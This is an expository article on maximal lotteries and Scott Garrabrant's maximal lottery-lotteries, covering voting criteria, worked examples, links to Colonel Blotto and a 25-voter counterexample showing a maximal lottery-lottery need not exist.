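# Maximal lotteries and Garrabrant's lottery-lotteries: combining conflicting values by randomized majority vote

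## How maximal lotteries turn conflicting rankings into one choice

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over a set of options that no other distribution beats in a majority comparison. The voting rule of the same name takes a ranking from each voter, computes such a distribution and draws the winner from it. It belongs to social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Peter Fishburn developed the rule in 1984. In October 2022 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant recommended it on the web forum LessWrong and proposed an extension, maximal lottery-lotteries, which also accounts for how strongly voters hold their preferences. He could not prove that the extension always yields a result.

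### Voting systems as functions

Garrabrant (2022), in *Voting Theory Introduction*, starts from a finite set C of candidates, which can be people, outcomes or policies. A utility function v measures how much a voter values each candidate, on a scale from 0 to 1. An electorate V is a probability distribution over utility functions. It can describe the shares of voters who hold each view, or someone's degrees of belief about what a single person values. A lottery is a probability distribution over C, and a voting system f is a function that maps each electorate V to a lottery f(V). Because V contains only proportions, doubling the size of every group of voters doesn't change it.

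Voting theorists usually add two restrictions. The system may use only each voter's ranking, and it must name one winner with certainty. Maximal lotteries keep the first restriction, so they ignore how strongly voters prefer one option to another. They drop the second because of four criteria that people would like a voting system to meet.

The oldest comes from the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. A Condorcet winner is a candidate c who beats every other candidate d in a one-on-one majority vote, meaning that a randomly drawn voter v has v(c) > v(d) with probability above 1/2. The Condorcet criterion requires f to elect such a candidate with probability 1 whenever one exists.

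Consistency requires that if two electorates V₀ and V₁ separately give the same result D, any mixture pV₀ + (1−p)V₁ also gives D. Participation, as Garrabrant defines it, requires that no voter get lower expected utility by voting than by staying home. Clones are candidates that appear next to each other in every voter's ranking, such as two drafts of one bill. Clone independence requires that replacing a group of clones with a single member not change any other candidate's chance of winning.

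### Why deterministic rules fail

Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that no deterministic rule can satisfy both the Condorcet criterion and consistency. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024) give a proof with only nine voters in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*. Take six voters in a symmetric cycle: two rank a>b>c, two rank b>c>a and two rank c>a>b. A deterministic rule must pick one candidate, so suppose it picks a; by symmetry, the same argument works for b or c. Now take three more voters, two with a>c>b and one with c>a>b. Among these three, a is the Condorcet winner, so the rule picks a again. Consistency then requires it to pick a for all nine voters together. But in the combined electorate c beats both a and b by 5 to 4, so the Condorcet criterion requires it to pick c.

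The problem arises because nothing in the six's rankings favors a, but the rule had to pick a anyway, and that choice then counted as agreement with the three. If the rule could assign a probability of one third to each option for the six, the two groups would have no shared result to preserve.

Participation also conflicts with the Condorcet criterion, though only in larger elections. The conflict is called the no-show paradox because some voter gets a better outcome by staying home. Hervé Moulin's 1988 proof used four candidates and 25 voters. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (Brandt, Geist and Peters, 2016) lowered the number of voters to 12 using an automated logic solver, which also found a rule that satisfies both criteria for up to 11 voters. Moulin showed that with three candidates, a rule can satisfy both criteria by electing the candidate whose worst one-on-one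 result is least bad, with a fixed order for breaking ties.

### Dominance, and why a maximal lottery exists

To compare two lotteries A and B, draw a candidate a from A, a candidate b from B and a voter v from V, all independently. A dominates B if

P(v(a) > v(b)) ≥ P(v(b) > v(a)).

In words, a random voter is at least as likely to prefer A's draw to B's as the reverse. The comparison uses only rankings. A lottery that dominates all the others is called a maximal lottery, but because the comparison can run in cycles, it isn't obvious that one exists.

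A maximal lottery always exists when C is finite. The proof uses a game in which Alice and Bob each secretly name a candidate. If Alice names x and Bob names y, Alice's payoff is the margin M(x, y), the share of voters who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. Bob's payoff is −M(x, y). Each player may randomize, and a randomized strategy is a lottery over candidates.

John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem applies to every finite two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. By the theorem, there is a number w such that Alice has a strategy that guarantees her at least w on average, and Bob has one that holds her to at most w. The game is symmetric, since M(x, y) = −M(y, x), so Bob can guarantee himself whatever Alice can guarantee herself. If w were positive, both players could guarantee themselves a gain, and if w were negative, each could hold the other to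 a loss. Both are impossible because their payoffs add up to zero. So w = 0, and Alice has a lottery whose expected payoff is at least 0 against anything Bob does, which is the definition of a maximal lottery. When both players use maximal lotteries, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

A computer can find the lottery quickly by linear programming. The lottery is unique if the number of voters is odd and no voter is indifferent between any two candidates. Otherwise, there can be several because of exact ties.

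Maximal lotteries satisfy the Condorcet criterion. Let c be a Condorcet winner, and suppose a maximal lottery A puts some probability on other candidates. If we compare A with the lottery that always picks c, voters are indifferent when A draws c, and a majority prefers c when A draws anyone else. Overall c does strictly better, so A does not dominate it, which contradicts A being maximal. Hence A puts all its probability on c.

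Consistency is easier still. If A dominates B in V₀ and in V₁, its expected margin over B is nonnegative in both. The margin in the merged electorate is a weighted average of those two numbers, so it is nonnegative as well. Since B was arbitrary, A is maximal for the merged electorate. (Where ties leave several maximal lotteries, this shows only that a shared one stays among them.)

### Nine voters in a cycle

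Suppose four voters rank a>b>c, three rank b>c>a and two rank c>a>b. Then a beats b by 6 to 3, a margin of 3; b beats c by 7 to 2, a margin of 5; and c beats a by 5 to 4, a margin of 1. Each candidate loses to another by majority vote, so there is no Condorcet winner.

We want a lottery that breaks even against each candidate. It breaks even against a when the gains from drawing c cancel the losses from drawing b, so 1·p(c) = 3·p(b). Against b the condition is 3·p(a) = 5·p(c), and against c it is 5·p(b) = 1·p(a). Since the probabilities must also add up to 1, the only solution is a with probability 5/9, b with 1/9 and c with 3/9. Each candidate's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

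| Lottery's opponent | Margin from drawing a | Margin from drawing b | Margin from drawing c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1/9 × (−3) | 3/9 × 1 | 0 |
| b | 5/9 × 3 | 0 | 3/9 × (−5) | 0 |
| c | 5/9 × (−1) | 1/9 × 5 | 0 | 0 |

Any other lottery is a mixture of a, b and c, so the maximal lottery ties with every one of those too.

### Origins and the uniqueness theorem

Germain Kreweras, a French mathematician, proposed a version of maximal lotteries in 1965 that counted only who beats whom, not by how much. For the nine voters above, it gives each candidate one third. *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons* (Fishburn, 1984) studied a family of such rules, which differ in how much extra weight a large majority gets, and showed that they never elect a candidate if there is another whom every voter prefers. Political scientists, economists, mathematicians and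 computer scientists later rediscovered the idea independently. Today "maximal lottery" usually means the version that uses plain margins.

The argument for maximal lotteries is a theorem from *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015). In the form Garrabrant cites, maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that satisfies the Condorcet criterion, consistency and clone independence. The paper's main version drops the Condorcet criterion and strengthens clone independence by also requiring clones to divide their joint share in the proportions they would get in a vote among themselves. Suppose c is replaced by two drafts that all nine voters rank next to each other, and a majority prefers the first. The first draft then gets c's full 3/9, the second gets nothing, and a and b keep their shares.

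None of the three conditions is redundant. For instance, cubing every margin before solving the game preserves the Condorcet criterion and clone independence but breaks consistency with four or more candidates. In the nine-voter example, cubing would raise a's chance from 5/9 to 125/153, about 82%.

The theorem assumes, among other things, that ties are rare and that the result changes continuously with the electorate. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) extended it from shares of voters to whole numbers of voters and found that it then needs an unlimited supply of possible candidates. With a finite supply of four or more candidates, rules that differ from maximal lotteries in some elections can also meet the paper's two consistency conditions. So the theorem is a stronger reason to adopt the rule as a general policy for all possible ballots than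 to prefer its answer in any single election.

### Participation, with a qualification

The rule fails participation as *Voting Theory Introduction* defines it, in terms of expected utility, although Garrabrant also lists participation among the rule's virtues. Brandt, Geist and Peters extended their 12-voter impossibility result to lotteries, showing that for any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner, there is an election with four candidates in which a voter with suitable utilities gets higher expected utility by not voting.

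Under maximal lotteries, voting can lower a voter's own expected utility even with only three candidates. Doubling the nine voters to eighteen leaves the lottery at 5/9 for a, 1/9 for b and 3/9 for c. If one more voter with a>b>c joins, the margins become 7 for a over b, 11 for b over c and 1 for c over a, and the lottery becomes 11/19 for a, 1/19 for b and 7/19 for c. The new voter's favorite gains a little, but their last choice also rises, from 33% to 37%. If this voter values a at 1, b at 0.9 and c at 0, their expected utility falls from about 0.66 to 0.63.

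Maximal lotteries do satisfy a pairwise form of participation. Let A be the maximal lottery before a newcomer arrives and B the one after. A does at least as well as B among the original voters, and B does at least as well as A once the newcomer is included. The newcomer's ballot is the only change, so the newcomer must prefer a draw from B to a draw from A at least as often as the reverse. *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (2015) shows, conversely, that under mild conditions a mechanism that never punishes participation must maximize total welfare. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) notes that when voters judge lotteries by pairwise comparison, the resulting rule is maximal lotteries.

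How much this matters depends on whether people judge lotteries by which one would more often give them the outcome they prefer. Someone who dreads c and barely distinguishes a from b does not judge them this way, because they also care how strongly they prefer one outcome to another.

### What the rule costs

A voter can sometimes gain by lying about their ranking. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker give an example in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes* with three voters, who rank a>d>c>b, c>b>a>d and b>d>a>c. The maximal lottery gives a, b and c one third each. If the third voter falsely reports b>d>c>a, the lottery gives b, c and d one third each. This replaces the chance of a with an equal chance of d, which the third voter prefers, so the lie benefits that voter whatever their exact utilities are. The paper also reports that where a Condorcet winner exists,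 no single voter can gain by lying, at least if voters compare lotteries pairwise.

Raising a candidate on a ballot can also lower that candidate's chance of winning. If two voters join the nine, one with b>a>c and one with c>a>b, the margins and the lottery don't change, because the two rankings are exact opposites. If the first of these voters then moves a to the top, the margin of a over b rises from 3 to 5, but a's probability falls from 5/9 to 5/11. Because a now beats b by more, a smaller probability on a is enough to keep b from beating the lottery, and the probability a loses goes to c.

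Adding a candidate can also have odd effects. When a and b are the only candidates and voters prefer a by 2 to 1, b has no chance of winning. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) shows that adding a third candidate who completes a symmetric cycle raises b's probability of winning from 0 to 1/3, even though no voter has changed their mind about a and b.

The remaining objection is that few people would accept a random draw for a presidency. However, most political elections that researchers have examined had a Condorcet winner, whom the rule elects without a draw. In *An Optimal Single-Winner Preferential Voting System Based on Game Theory*, Rivest and Shen simulated 10,000 elections with five candidates and 100 voters each, and about 64% had a Condorcet winner. On average, a net 3 voters in 100 preferred the maximal lottery's winner to the winner under plurality voting, which elects the candidate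 with the most first places. The advantage over the Schulze method, a deterministic rule that also satisfies the Condorcet criterion, was less than a hundredth of a voter. In ordinary elections, then, the case for maximal lotteries over a good deterministic rule rests mainly on the criteria and on fairness in cycles, because the average results are so close.

### Random dictatorship and the 51% test

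Random dictatorship, the best-known alternative that uses chance, draws one voter at random and elects that voter's favorite. For the nine voters, it elects a with probability 4/9, b with probability 3/9 and c with probability 2/9. Nobody can gain by lying, because a ballot counts only if its owner is drawn, and then an honest ballot elects the owner's first choice. Allan Gibbard's 1977 work implies that every other kind of rule either sometimes rewards lying or sometimes elects a candidate that everyone ranks below some other candidate. Random dictatorship is also consistent and independent of clones, but it fails the Condorcet criterion.

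To choose between maximal lotteries and random dictatorship, Garrabrant considers a vote between c and d in which 51% prefer c. If c should win for certain, that is a reason to prefer maximal lotteries, and if c should win with probability 51%, that is a reason to prefer random dictatorship. He also compares an election to a war it replaces, with votes standing for resources. If the side with more resources would surely win the war, the majority should get everything. If each side's chance of winning would be proportional to its resources, the lottery should give each option a probability proportional to its votes.

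The test shows that under maximal lotteries 49% of the electorate can end up with no influence, and that a shift of two points reverses the outcome completely. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) finds similar sensitivity even when no majority reverses. Garrabrant also points out a drawback of proportional chances. If one voter in a hundred wants something terrible, random dictatorship chooses it one time in a hundred, whereas maximal lotteries never choose it if the other 99 all prefer the same alternative.

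A vote between two candidates also doesn't show whether either is a good compromise. Suppose 49 voters rank a>c>b, 49 rank b>c>a and 2 put c first. Candidate c beats each rival by 51 to 49, so the maximal lottery always elects c. Random dictatorship elects c only 2% of the time and otherwise gives about half the voters their last choice. Whether c deserves to win depends on whether the 98 voters who rank c second find c nearly as good as their favorite or nearly as bad as their last choice, but their rankings are the same in both cases.

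## How lottery-lotteries take strength of preference into account

Garrabrant illustrates the problem with using only rankings through an election in which three voters each want to be leader. Each voter gets utility 1 from leading and 0 from someone else leading. The fourth candidate is anarchy, meaning no leader, which gives everyone a small utility ε, below 1/3. When anarchy runs against any one leader, the other two voters choose anarchy, so it is the Condorcet winner and maximal lotteries elect it with certainty. But all three voters would rather draw a leader at random, which gives each of them an expected utility of 1/3.

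No rule based only on rankings can avoid this mistake, because the rankings would be the same if anarchy were worth 1 − ε to everyone, and anarchy would then be the right choice. The example also doesn't assume that living under a rival is tolerable. Someone who dreads it enough to prefer anarchy to a one-in-three chance of power has an ε above 1/3.

Zeckhauser's *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives* (1969) gives an earlier example of the problem, in which a club must choose one entertainment for 50 football fanatics, 50 ballet enthusiasts and one lover of musical comedy. The football fans find the musical only slightly better than the ballet, and the ballet fans find it only slightly better than football. The musical wins both of its one-on-one votes by 51 to 50, but a coin toss between football and ballet would beat it 100 to 1.

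### Two levels of chance

An obvious remedy is to let lotteries run as candidates, have voters judge them by expected utility, and choose the lottery that beats all the others, but the anarchy example has no such lottery. The even lottery, which gives the three leaders chances of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), loses by two votes to one to (1/2, 1/2, 0), because the first two voters gain at the third's expense. That lottery loses to (0, 0.6, 0.4), which loses to (0.5, 0, 0.5), which loses to (0.55, 0.45, 0), which loses to (0, 0.6, 0.4) again. Every lottery loses to some other, because one can always take probability from one leader and divide it between the other two.

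Zeckhauser showed that the difficulty is general. Suppose a lottery mixes candidate a with another lottery M. Every voter who prefers one of the two to the other ranks the mixture between them, so whichever one a majority prefers also beats the mixture. Except in the case of exact ties, only a candidate chosen with certainty could beat everything else, and the musical example shows that even a Condorcet winner can lose to a lottery.

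Garrabrant's answer is to randomize once more. A lottery-lottery is a probability distribution over lotteries. To compare two of them, F and G, draw a lottery A from F, a lottery B from G and a voter v from the electorate. The voter compares the expected utilities v(A) and v(B), and F dominates G if

P(v(A) > v(B)) ≥ P(v(B) > v(A)).

A maximal lottery-lottery dominates every other lottery-lottery. To hold the election, draw a lottery from it and then draw the winner from that lottery.

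Voters thus average over the inner lottery and vote on draws from the outer one. The rule needs both steps. If voters compared only the candidates finally drawn, the rule would reduce to maximal lotteries and elect anarchy. If they averaged over both levels, they would be comparing single lotteries again, and the cycles would return.

Dominance depends on vote counts, so a 3–0 win weighs more than a 2–1 win. Counting votes rather than just wins matters when groups differ in size. In *Party objectives in the "Divide a dollar" electoral competition*, Laslier studied two parties that offer divisions of a dollar among three unequal groups. All individuals do equally well on average when the parties maximize expected votes, but members of small groups do better when the parties maximize their chance of winning.

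### Voters as battlefields

In the game of Colonel Blotto, two officers each divide one unit of resources among several battlefields. Whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it, and they split it if they send the same amount. Each officer wants to win as many battlefields as possible. Émile Borel introduced the game in 1921, according to *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game* (2020).

Garrabrant's follow-up post, *Open Problem in Voting Theory*, explains that a maximal lottery-lottery is an optimal randomized strategy in a generalized version of this game. With finitely many voters of equal weight, each voter is a battlefield, and choosing a candidate whom a voter values at 0.7 sends 0.7 units there. Choosing a lottery sends the average of what its candidates would send. An officer may therefore choose any point in the convex hull of the candidates, which consists of the candidates' own points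 and all mixtures of them.

In the anarchy example, the leaders are the points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and their mixtures are exactly the ways to divide one unit among three battlefields. Anarchy is the point (ε, ε, ε), which uses only 3ε of the unit. So the example is the original Blotto game with three battlefields, plus an option to hold some forces back.

Most elections don't match the original game as closely. The classical solutions listed in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games* (2026) cover variations in the number of battlefields, their values and the players' budgets. But arbitrary utilities also change which divisions of resources are possible, and nobody has proved that a solution always exists.

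### Solving the anarchy example

Suppose the outer lottery draws splits in such a way that each leader's share, looked at alone, is uniform between 0 and 2/3. Let a challenger propose any lottery, and let b₁, b₂ and b₃ be the expected utilities it gives the three voters. Voter 1 prefers the challenger when leader 1's share in the drawn split is below b₁. The probability of that is 3b₁/2, or 1 if b₁ is above 2/3. The same holds for the other two voters, so on average the challenger wins at most

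(1/3) × (3b₁/2 + 3b₂/2 + 3b₃/2) = (b₁ + b₂ + b₃)/2

of the comparisons. If the challenger's lottery contains only leaders, the three utilities add up to 1. If it elects anarchy with probability p, they add up to 1 − p(1 − 3ε), which is less. The challenger therefore wins at most half the time, and ties have probability zero. A challenger who randomizes over several lotteries only averages such results, so the distribution is a maximal lottery-lottery.

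| Challenger | Voter 1 prefers it | Voter 2 prefers it | Voter 3 prefers it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Leader 1 for certain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Anarchy, with ε = 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

For ε up to 2/3, anarchy wins 3ε/2 of the comparisons, so it loses exactly when ε is below 1/3. Since a share that is uniform between 0 and 2/3 averages 1/3, each leader has a one-in-three chance of winning. These are the same final odds as in the even split, which a challenger can beat by knowing it in advance. No challenger can reliably beat a split drawn at random.

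Three shares can each be uniform and still add up to 1, as *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game* (Gross and Wagner, RAND Corporation memorandum, 1950) shows with a geometric method. Inscribe a circle in an equilateral triangle of height 1 and put a hemisphere on the circle. Pick a random point on the hemisphere's surface and project it straight down into the triangle. The shares are the projected point's distances to the three sides. They always add up to the triangle's height, and each is uniform because the area of a slice of a sphere depends only on the slice's thickness.

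*Distributive politics* (Laslier and Picard, 2000) traces this solution to a course that Borel taught in 1936–37 and Jean Ville edited for publication in 1938. The course also gave a second solution, which spreads the splits over a hexagon inside the triangle. Gross and Wagner found that six smaller hexagons can replace the large one, and six still smaller ones can replace each of those, without changing the distribution of any single share. They called the resulting patterns "snowflakes". So the maximal lottery-lottery isn't unique, though all these versions give each leader a one-third chance.

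The same argument works for n voters who each want to lead. Laslier and Picard proved that any distribution in which each share is uniform between 0 and 2/n is optimal, and that no optimal strategy gives anyone more than twice the average share. They were studying how unequally two parties competing for votes would promise to divide a euro. For three leaders, their formula for the hemisphere method implies that the largest, middle and smallest shares in a single drawn split average about 55%, 33% and 12%. The inner lottery is usually lopsided, but the rule is fair because each leader is equally likely to get the largest share.

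### Lotteries as candidates

Garrabrant proposes a criterion called lottery independence. It requires that adding a fixed lottery over the existing candidates as an extra candidate not change anyone's final chance of election. Voters judge the lottery by its expected utility, and if it wins, a draw from it decides who takes office. The criterion strengthens clone independence, because the new candidate is like a clone whose original becomes known only after the vote.

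Maximal lotteries fail this test. In the anarchy example, if we add a candidate called "random leader", it beats anarchy 3–0 and each individual leader 2–1, so it becomes the Condorcet winner and anarchy's chance falls from 1 to 0. If we also add the lottery (1/2, 1/2, 0), it beats "random leader", anarchy and the third leader, and ties with the first two leaders. Every maximal lottery then gives the third leader no chance. Whoever chooses which lotteries go on the ballot can therefore decide much of the election. Maximal lottery-lotteries remove that power by applying the maximal lottery rule with every possible lottery as a candidate from the start.

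Only maximal lotteries satisfy the Condorcet criterion, consistency and clone independence together, so any other rule has to give up at least one. Garrabrant replaces the Condorcet criterion with a weaker one. A lottery Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate and every lottery in a majority vote. The lottery Condorcet criterion requires the rule to elect such a candidate with certainty. Anarchy is not a lottery Condorcet winner when ε is below 1/3, because it loses 3–0 to the even split.

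Anarchy is maximal only when ε is at least 1/2, because then no lottery can give two voters more than anarchy does. When ε is between 1/3 and 1/2, anarchy beats the solution with uniform shares but loses 2–1 to (1/2, 1/2, 0), so neither anarchy nor the solution with uniform shares is maximal.

The criterion also distinguishes the two cases that have identical rankings in the election where 49 voters rank a>c>b, 49 rank b>c>a and 2 put c first. Suppose each voter values their favorite at 1 and their last choice at 0. The first group prefers a lottery between a and b to c only if a's chance exceeds the value they put on c, and the second group prefers it only if b's chance exceeds the value they put on c. If the two groups' values for c add up to more than 1, no lottery between a and b can meet both conditions. Zeckhauser derived this result for three voters. When both groups value c at 0.6,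 c beats every lottery by at least 51 to 49 and wins outright, but when both value it at 0.1, a coin toss between a and b beats c by 98 to 2.

Garrabrant conjectured that maximal lottery-lotteries are the only rule that satisfies consistency, the lottery Condorcet criterion and lottery independence, but he wrote in a later edit that the rule may not be consistent. The proof for maximal lotteries carries over when two electorates share the same maximal lottery-lottery. But consistency concerns the candidates' final chances, and different lottery-lotteries can produce the same ones. For example, three candidates can each have a one-third chance if the even split is always drawn, or if the split is random and each candidate's share is uniformly distributed. Two electorates could therefore agree on the final chances without sharing a lottery-lottery, and the merged electorate is not guaranteed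 to keep those chances. Garrabrant's argument for participation has the same gap. He suspects that a weaker form of consistency, or a stronger form of participation, could be used to characterize the rule instead.

### What a majority can still do

If 51% of voters have the same favorite, that candidate always wins. Those voters prefer a certain win for their favorite to any other lottery, so the favorite is a lottery Condorcet winner. *Geometrically Maximal Lottery Lotteries Exist*, a later forum post, gives an example in which 51% of voters value A at 0.6, B at 0.55 and C at 0, while everyone else puts C first and values A at 0. A wins with certainty, even though its supporters would lose only 0.05 if B won instead.

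The objection is stronger when the minority likes the compromise too. Suppose 51 voters value A at 1, B at 0.95 and C at 0, and 49 value C at 1, B at 0.95 and A at 0. B would give every voter 0.95, but the rule still elects A, which gives the 49 voters 0.

Garrabrant accepts this. He replied to the post, saying he means the rule as a "steelman of majoritarianism", the best version of the view that majorities should decide, and that he doesn't like majoritarianism himself. The post proposes comparing geometric means of the voters' utilities, which he regards as a different rule. Under his rule, strength of preference affects how each voter compares lotteries, but a minority's strong feelings never outweigh a majority's mild ones.

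A commenter on Garrabrant's proposal suggested a proportional variant that uses random dictatorship as a benchmark and allows only lotteries that score at least as high on every ballot. A group with x% of the votes can then secure at least an x% chance for its candidate by rating that candidate 1 and all others 0. In the example with 51 and 49 voters, the benchmark gives the minority an expected utility of 0.49. The majority's favorite among the permitted lotteries elects A about 48% of the time and B about 52%, which also gives the minority exactly 0.49. The variant therefore gives the majority all the gains from compromise.

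In *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons (2020) also looked for methods that give minorities their share of effective power, even when people vote strategically. In later simulations, Heitzig and co-authors found that such methods produce about as much total welfare as common voting rules. In their experiment with real money, a sizable fraction of participants preferred a randomized method to plurality voting, but those in the majority strongly preferred majority rule.

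### Ballots and exaggeration

Lottery-lotteries need more information than a ranking, but voters only have to give one number per candidate, not list their preferences over every gamble. A voter can set their favorite at 1 and their last choice at 0. They would then value another candidate at 0.7 if they were indifferent between that candidate and a gamble with a 70% chance of the favorite and a 30% chance of the last choice. People may find it hard to judge these numbers accurately.

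They may also have reasons to answer dishonestly. Under score voting, which elects the candidate with the highest total rating, voters gain by rating every candidate either 0 or 1. Under lottery-lotteries, a voter gains nothing by stretching their whole rating scale, because the rule uses only which lotteries each voter prefers to which others. But a voter can still gain by misreporting where the middle candidates fall on that scale. Garrabrant says the rule is not strategy-proof, because it sometimes takes value from a voter until that voter is indifferent, and the voter can limit how much it takes by lying.

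In the proportional variant, for example, if just one of the 49 minority voters claims to value B at 0.5 instead of 0.95, a lottery between A and B must elect B 98% of the time to match the benchmark on that ballot. The majority still prefers that lottery to any that gives C a chance, so it becomes the result. The liar's true expected utility rises from 0.49 to about 0.93.

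## Whether a maximal lottery-lottery always exists

Garrabrant conjectured that for every finite set of candidates and every electorate, some lottery-lottery dominates all others. The conjecture is false. In a later comment on his post, a reader described an electorate of 25 voters choosing among three candidates for which no maximal lottery-lottery exists. AI did most of the work of finding the disproof, and Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, has verified it.

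The rule as Garrabrant defined it therefore has no solution for some electorates. A solution does exist when voters choose from a finite list of lotteries or when opinions vary smoothly across the electorate.

### Finite lists of lotteries

*Open Problem in Voting Theory* proves that for any finite, nonempty set D of lotteries, some distribution over D dominates every other distribution over D. We can reuse the game from the proof for ordinary maximal lotteries, with Alice and Bob picking lotteries from D instead of candidates. Because D is finite, Alice again has a randomized strategy that earns at least 0 on average whatever Bob does. That strategy is such a distribution.

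An election could therefore allow only lotteries whose probabilities are multiples of 1/n. With three candidates and n = 100, that leaves 5,151 lotteries. Garrabrant pointed out that people could use such a system without settling the conjecture.

The proof doesn't extend to all lotteries because a game with infinitely many options may have no equilibrium. If Alice and Bob each name a whole number and the larger number wins, any strategy almost always loses to a large enough number. The set of all lotteries, by contrast, is compact, which here means closed and bounded, and a game on a compact set always has an equilibrium if small changes in strategy cause only small changes in payoff.

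Lottery-lotteries fail that last condition even with a single voter. Suppose the voter values x at 1 and y at 0, and Bob offers x with probability 0.5. Alice wins if she offers x with probability 0.501 and loses if she offers it with probability 0.499, so her payoff jumps between 1 and −1 as her offer passes Bob's. This game still has an equilibrium, in which both players offer x for certain, but the general theorem does not guarantee one.

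Auctions have similar jumps, because a slightly higher bid can change who wins. Economists have proved many existence theorems for such games, but Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat searched this literature and found none that applied. Some electorates have no maximal lottery-lottery, so no theorem could have proved existence for all of them.

### What the computations showed

Garrabrant also computed solutions for one electorate with three voters and three candidates. He chose utilities "in general position", meaning without special coincidences. With an odd number of such voters, each grid has exactly one maximal distribution.

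| Grid | Number of lotteries | Final chances of the three candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 1/30 | 496 | 0.262, 0.415, 0.323 |
| Multiples of 1/40 | 861 | 0.263, 0.417, 0.320 |

The largest grid he solved used multiples of 1/45. He guessed that the solutions converge as the grid gets finer and that their limit is a maximal lottery-lottery.

The two rows differ by at most 0.003, which is weak evidence that this electorate's final chances converge, but no evidence that the limit is maximal. The grid solutions of every electorate have at least one limit because the space is compact, and this includes the electorate with no maximal lottery-lottery. A limit can lose to a challenger that none of the grid solutions lost to, because narrow wins can become ties in the limit.

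The solution on the coarser grid was also surprisingly complicated. It spread its probability over a large part of the triangle of possible lotteries, with irregular gaps, and gave most of the lotteries it used between about 0.1% and 2% each. Garrabrant guessed that the exact solutions are usually fractals. He suspected that an equilibrium must balance many constraints, and that where this would require putting probability outside the triangle, the boundary prevents it and the corrections ripple back inward. He thought the "snowflake" solutions of Colonel Blotto supported his guess. A grid of 861 points is too coarse to confirm that the exact solution is a fractal.

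### An electorate with no solution

The counterexample has four types of voter:

| Number of voters | Value of x | Value of y | Value of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Candidate z is the Condorcet winner, since it beats both x and y by 9 votes to 8 with 8 voters indifferent. But z loses to lotteries very close to it. If we move a little probability from z to x and y, with more going to y, the first and third groups gain, so the new lottery beats z by 16 to 9. A coin toss between x and z beats that lottery by 16 to 9, and z beats the coin toss by 9 to 8.

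A cycle like this doesn't rule out a randomized solution, so the disproof has to cover every possible lottery-lottery. It shows that each one loses to at least one of five challengers.

Suppose M were a maximal lottery-lottery. Then the average net vote for a draw from M would be at least 0 against any fixed challenger, including one nudged slightly toward some other lottery. As the nudge shrinks to nothing, it affects only the voters who were indifferent, and it breaks their ties in a definite direction. The average net vote must therefore be at least 0 with the ties broken that way. Any weighted sum of such net votes, with positive weights, must also average at least 0 under M.

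The commenter gives five challengers and weights for which the weighted sum is negative for every lottery:

- z itself, with weight 57
- z nudged toward the lottery (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), with weight 4
- a coin toss between x and z, with weight 43
- the same coin toss nudged toward z, with weight 26
- a coin toss between x and y nudged toward (0, 1/4, 3/4), with weight 6

The table shows the net votes for five lotteries, written as the chances of x, y and z.

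| Lottery | Against z | Against z, nudged | Against x–z toss | Against x–z toss, nudged | Against x–y toss, nudged | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | −7 | 1 | 1 | −7 | −1 |
| (1/8, 1/4, 5/8) | 7 | 7 | −7 | −7 | 9 | −2 |
| (1/4, 0, 3/4) | −1 | 7 | 1 | 1 | −7 | −2 |
| (1/2, 0, 1/2) | −1 | 7 | 0 | −1 | 9 | −1 |
| (5/8, 1/4, 1/8) | −9 | −9 | 7 | 7 | 9 | −12 |

There are infinitely many other lotteries, but the net votes depend only on which side of a few straight lines a lottery lies. The 45 lotteries whose probabilities are multiples of 1/8 cover every case, and the sum is at most −1 for each of them. The sum's average under M is therefore negative, which contradicts the assumption that M is maximal.

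The commenter had looked at the same four types of voter about a year before the AI found the disproof. People had written the definitions and the theorem's statement in Lean before the AI found its proof, so the AI could not adjust the claim to fit.

The same numbers also rule out lottery-lotteries that come arbitrarily close to being maximal. The five weights add up to 136, so every lottery-lottery loses to at least one of the challengers by an average of at least 1/136 of a vote. With 25 voters, that is a margin of 1/3400, or about 0.03% of the electorate. This is only a lower bound, so the smallest achievable worst-case loss could be larger.

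We can't tell from the counterexample how common such electorates are. Three of the four types are exactly indifferent between two candidates, and the third type places z exactly halfway between x and y. Garrabrant's three voters have no such coincidences, and the counterexample doesn't settle whether a maximal lottery-lottery exists for them.

### Where the attempted proofs broke down

Before the disproof, a commenter tried to construct a maximal lottery-lottery with an algorithm called follow the regularized leader. It produces a sequence of lottery-lotteries, each chosen to do as well as possible against a weighted record of all the earlier ones, with a bonus for spreading its probability widely. In the long run, a challenger can keep beating the sequence by a fixed margin only if its own probability is infinitely concentrated, which rules out challengers that spread their probability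 over a continuous range.

To finish the proof, the commenter needed to show that if any challenger beats the limit of the sequence, a spread-out one does too. Garrabrant doubted that this holds at the boundary of the space, and the commenter agreed that it doesn't. If 90% of voters care only about keeping one candidate out, a spread-out challenger can't beat a lottery that gives that candidate no chance, because a spread-out challenger always gives the candidate some chance. The commenter repaired this step by treating each possible set of electable candidates separately.

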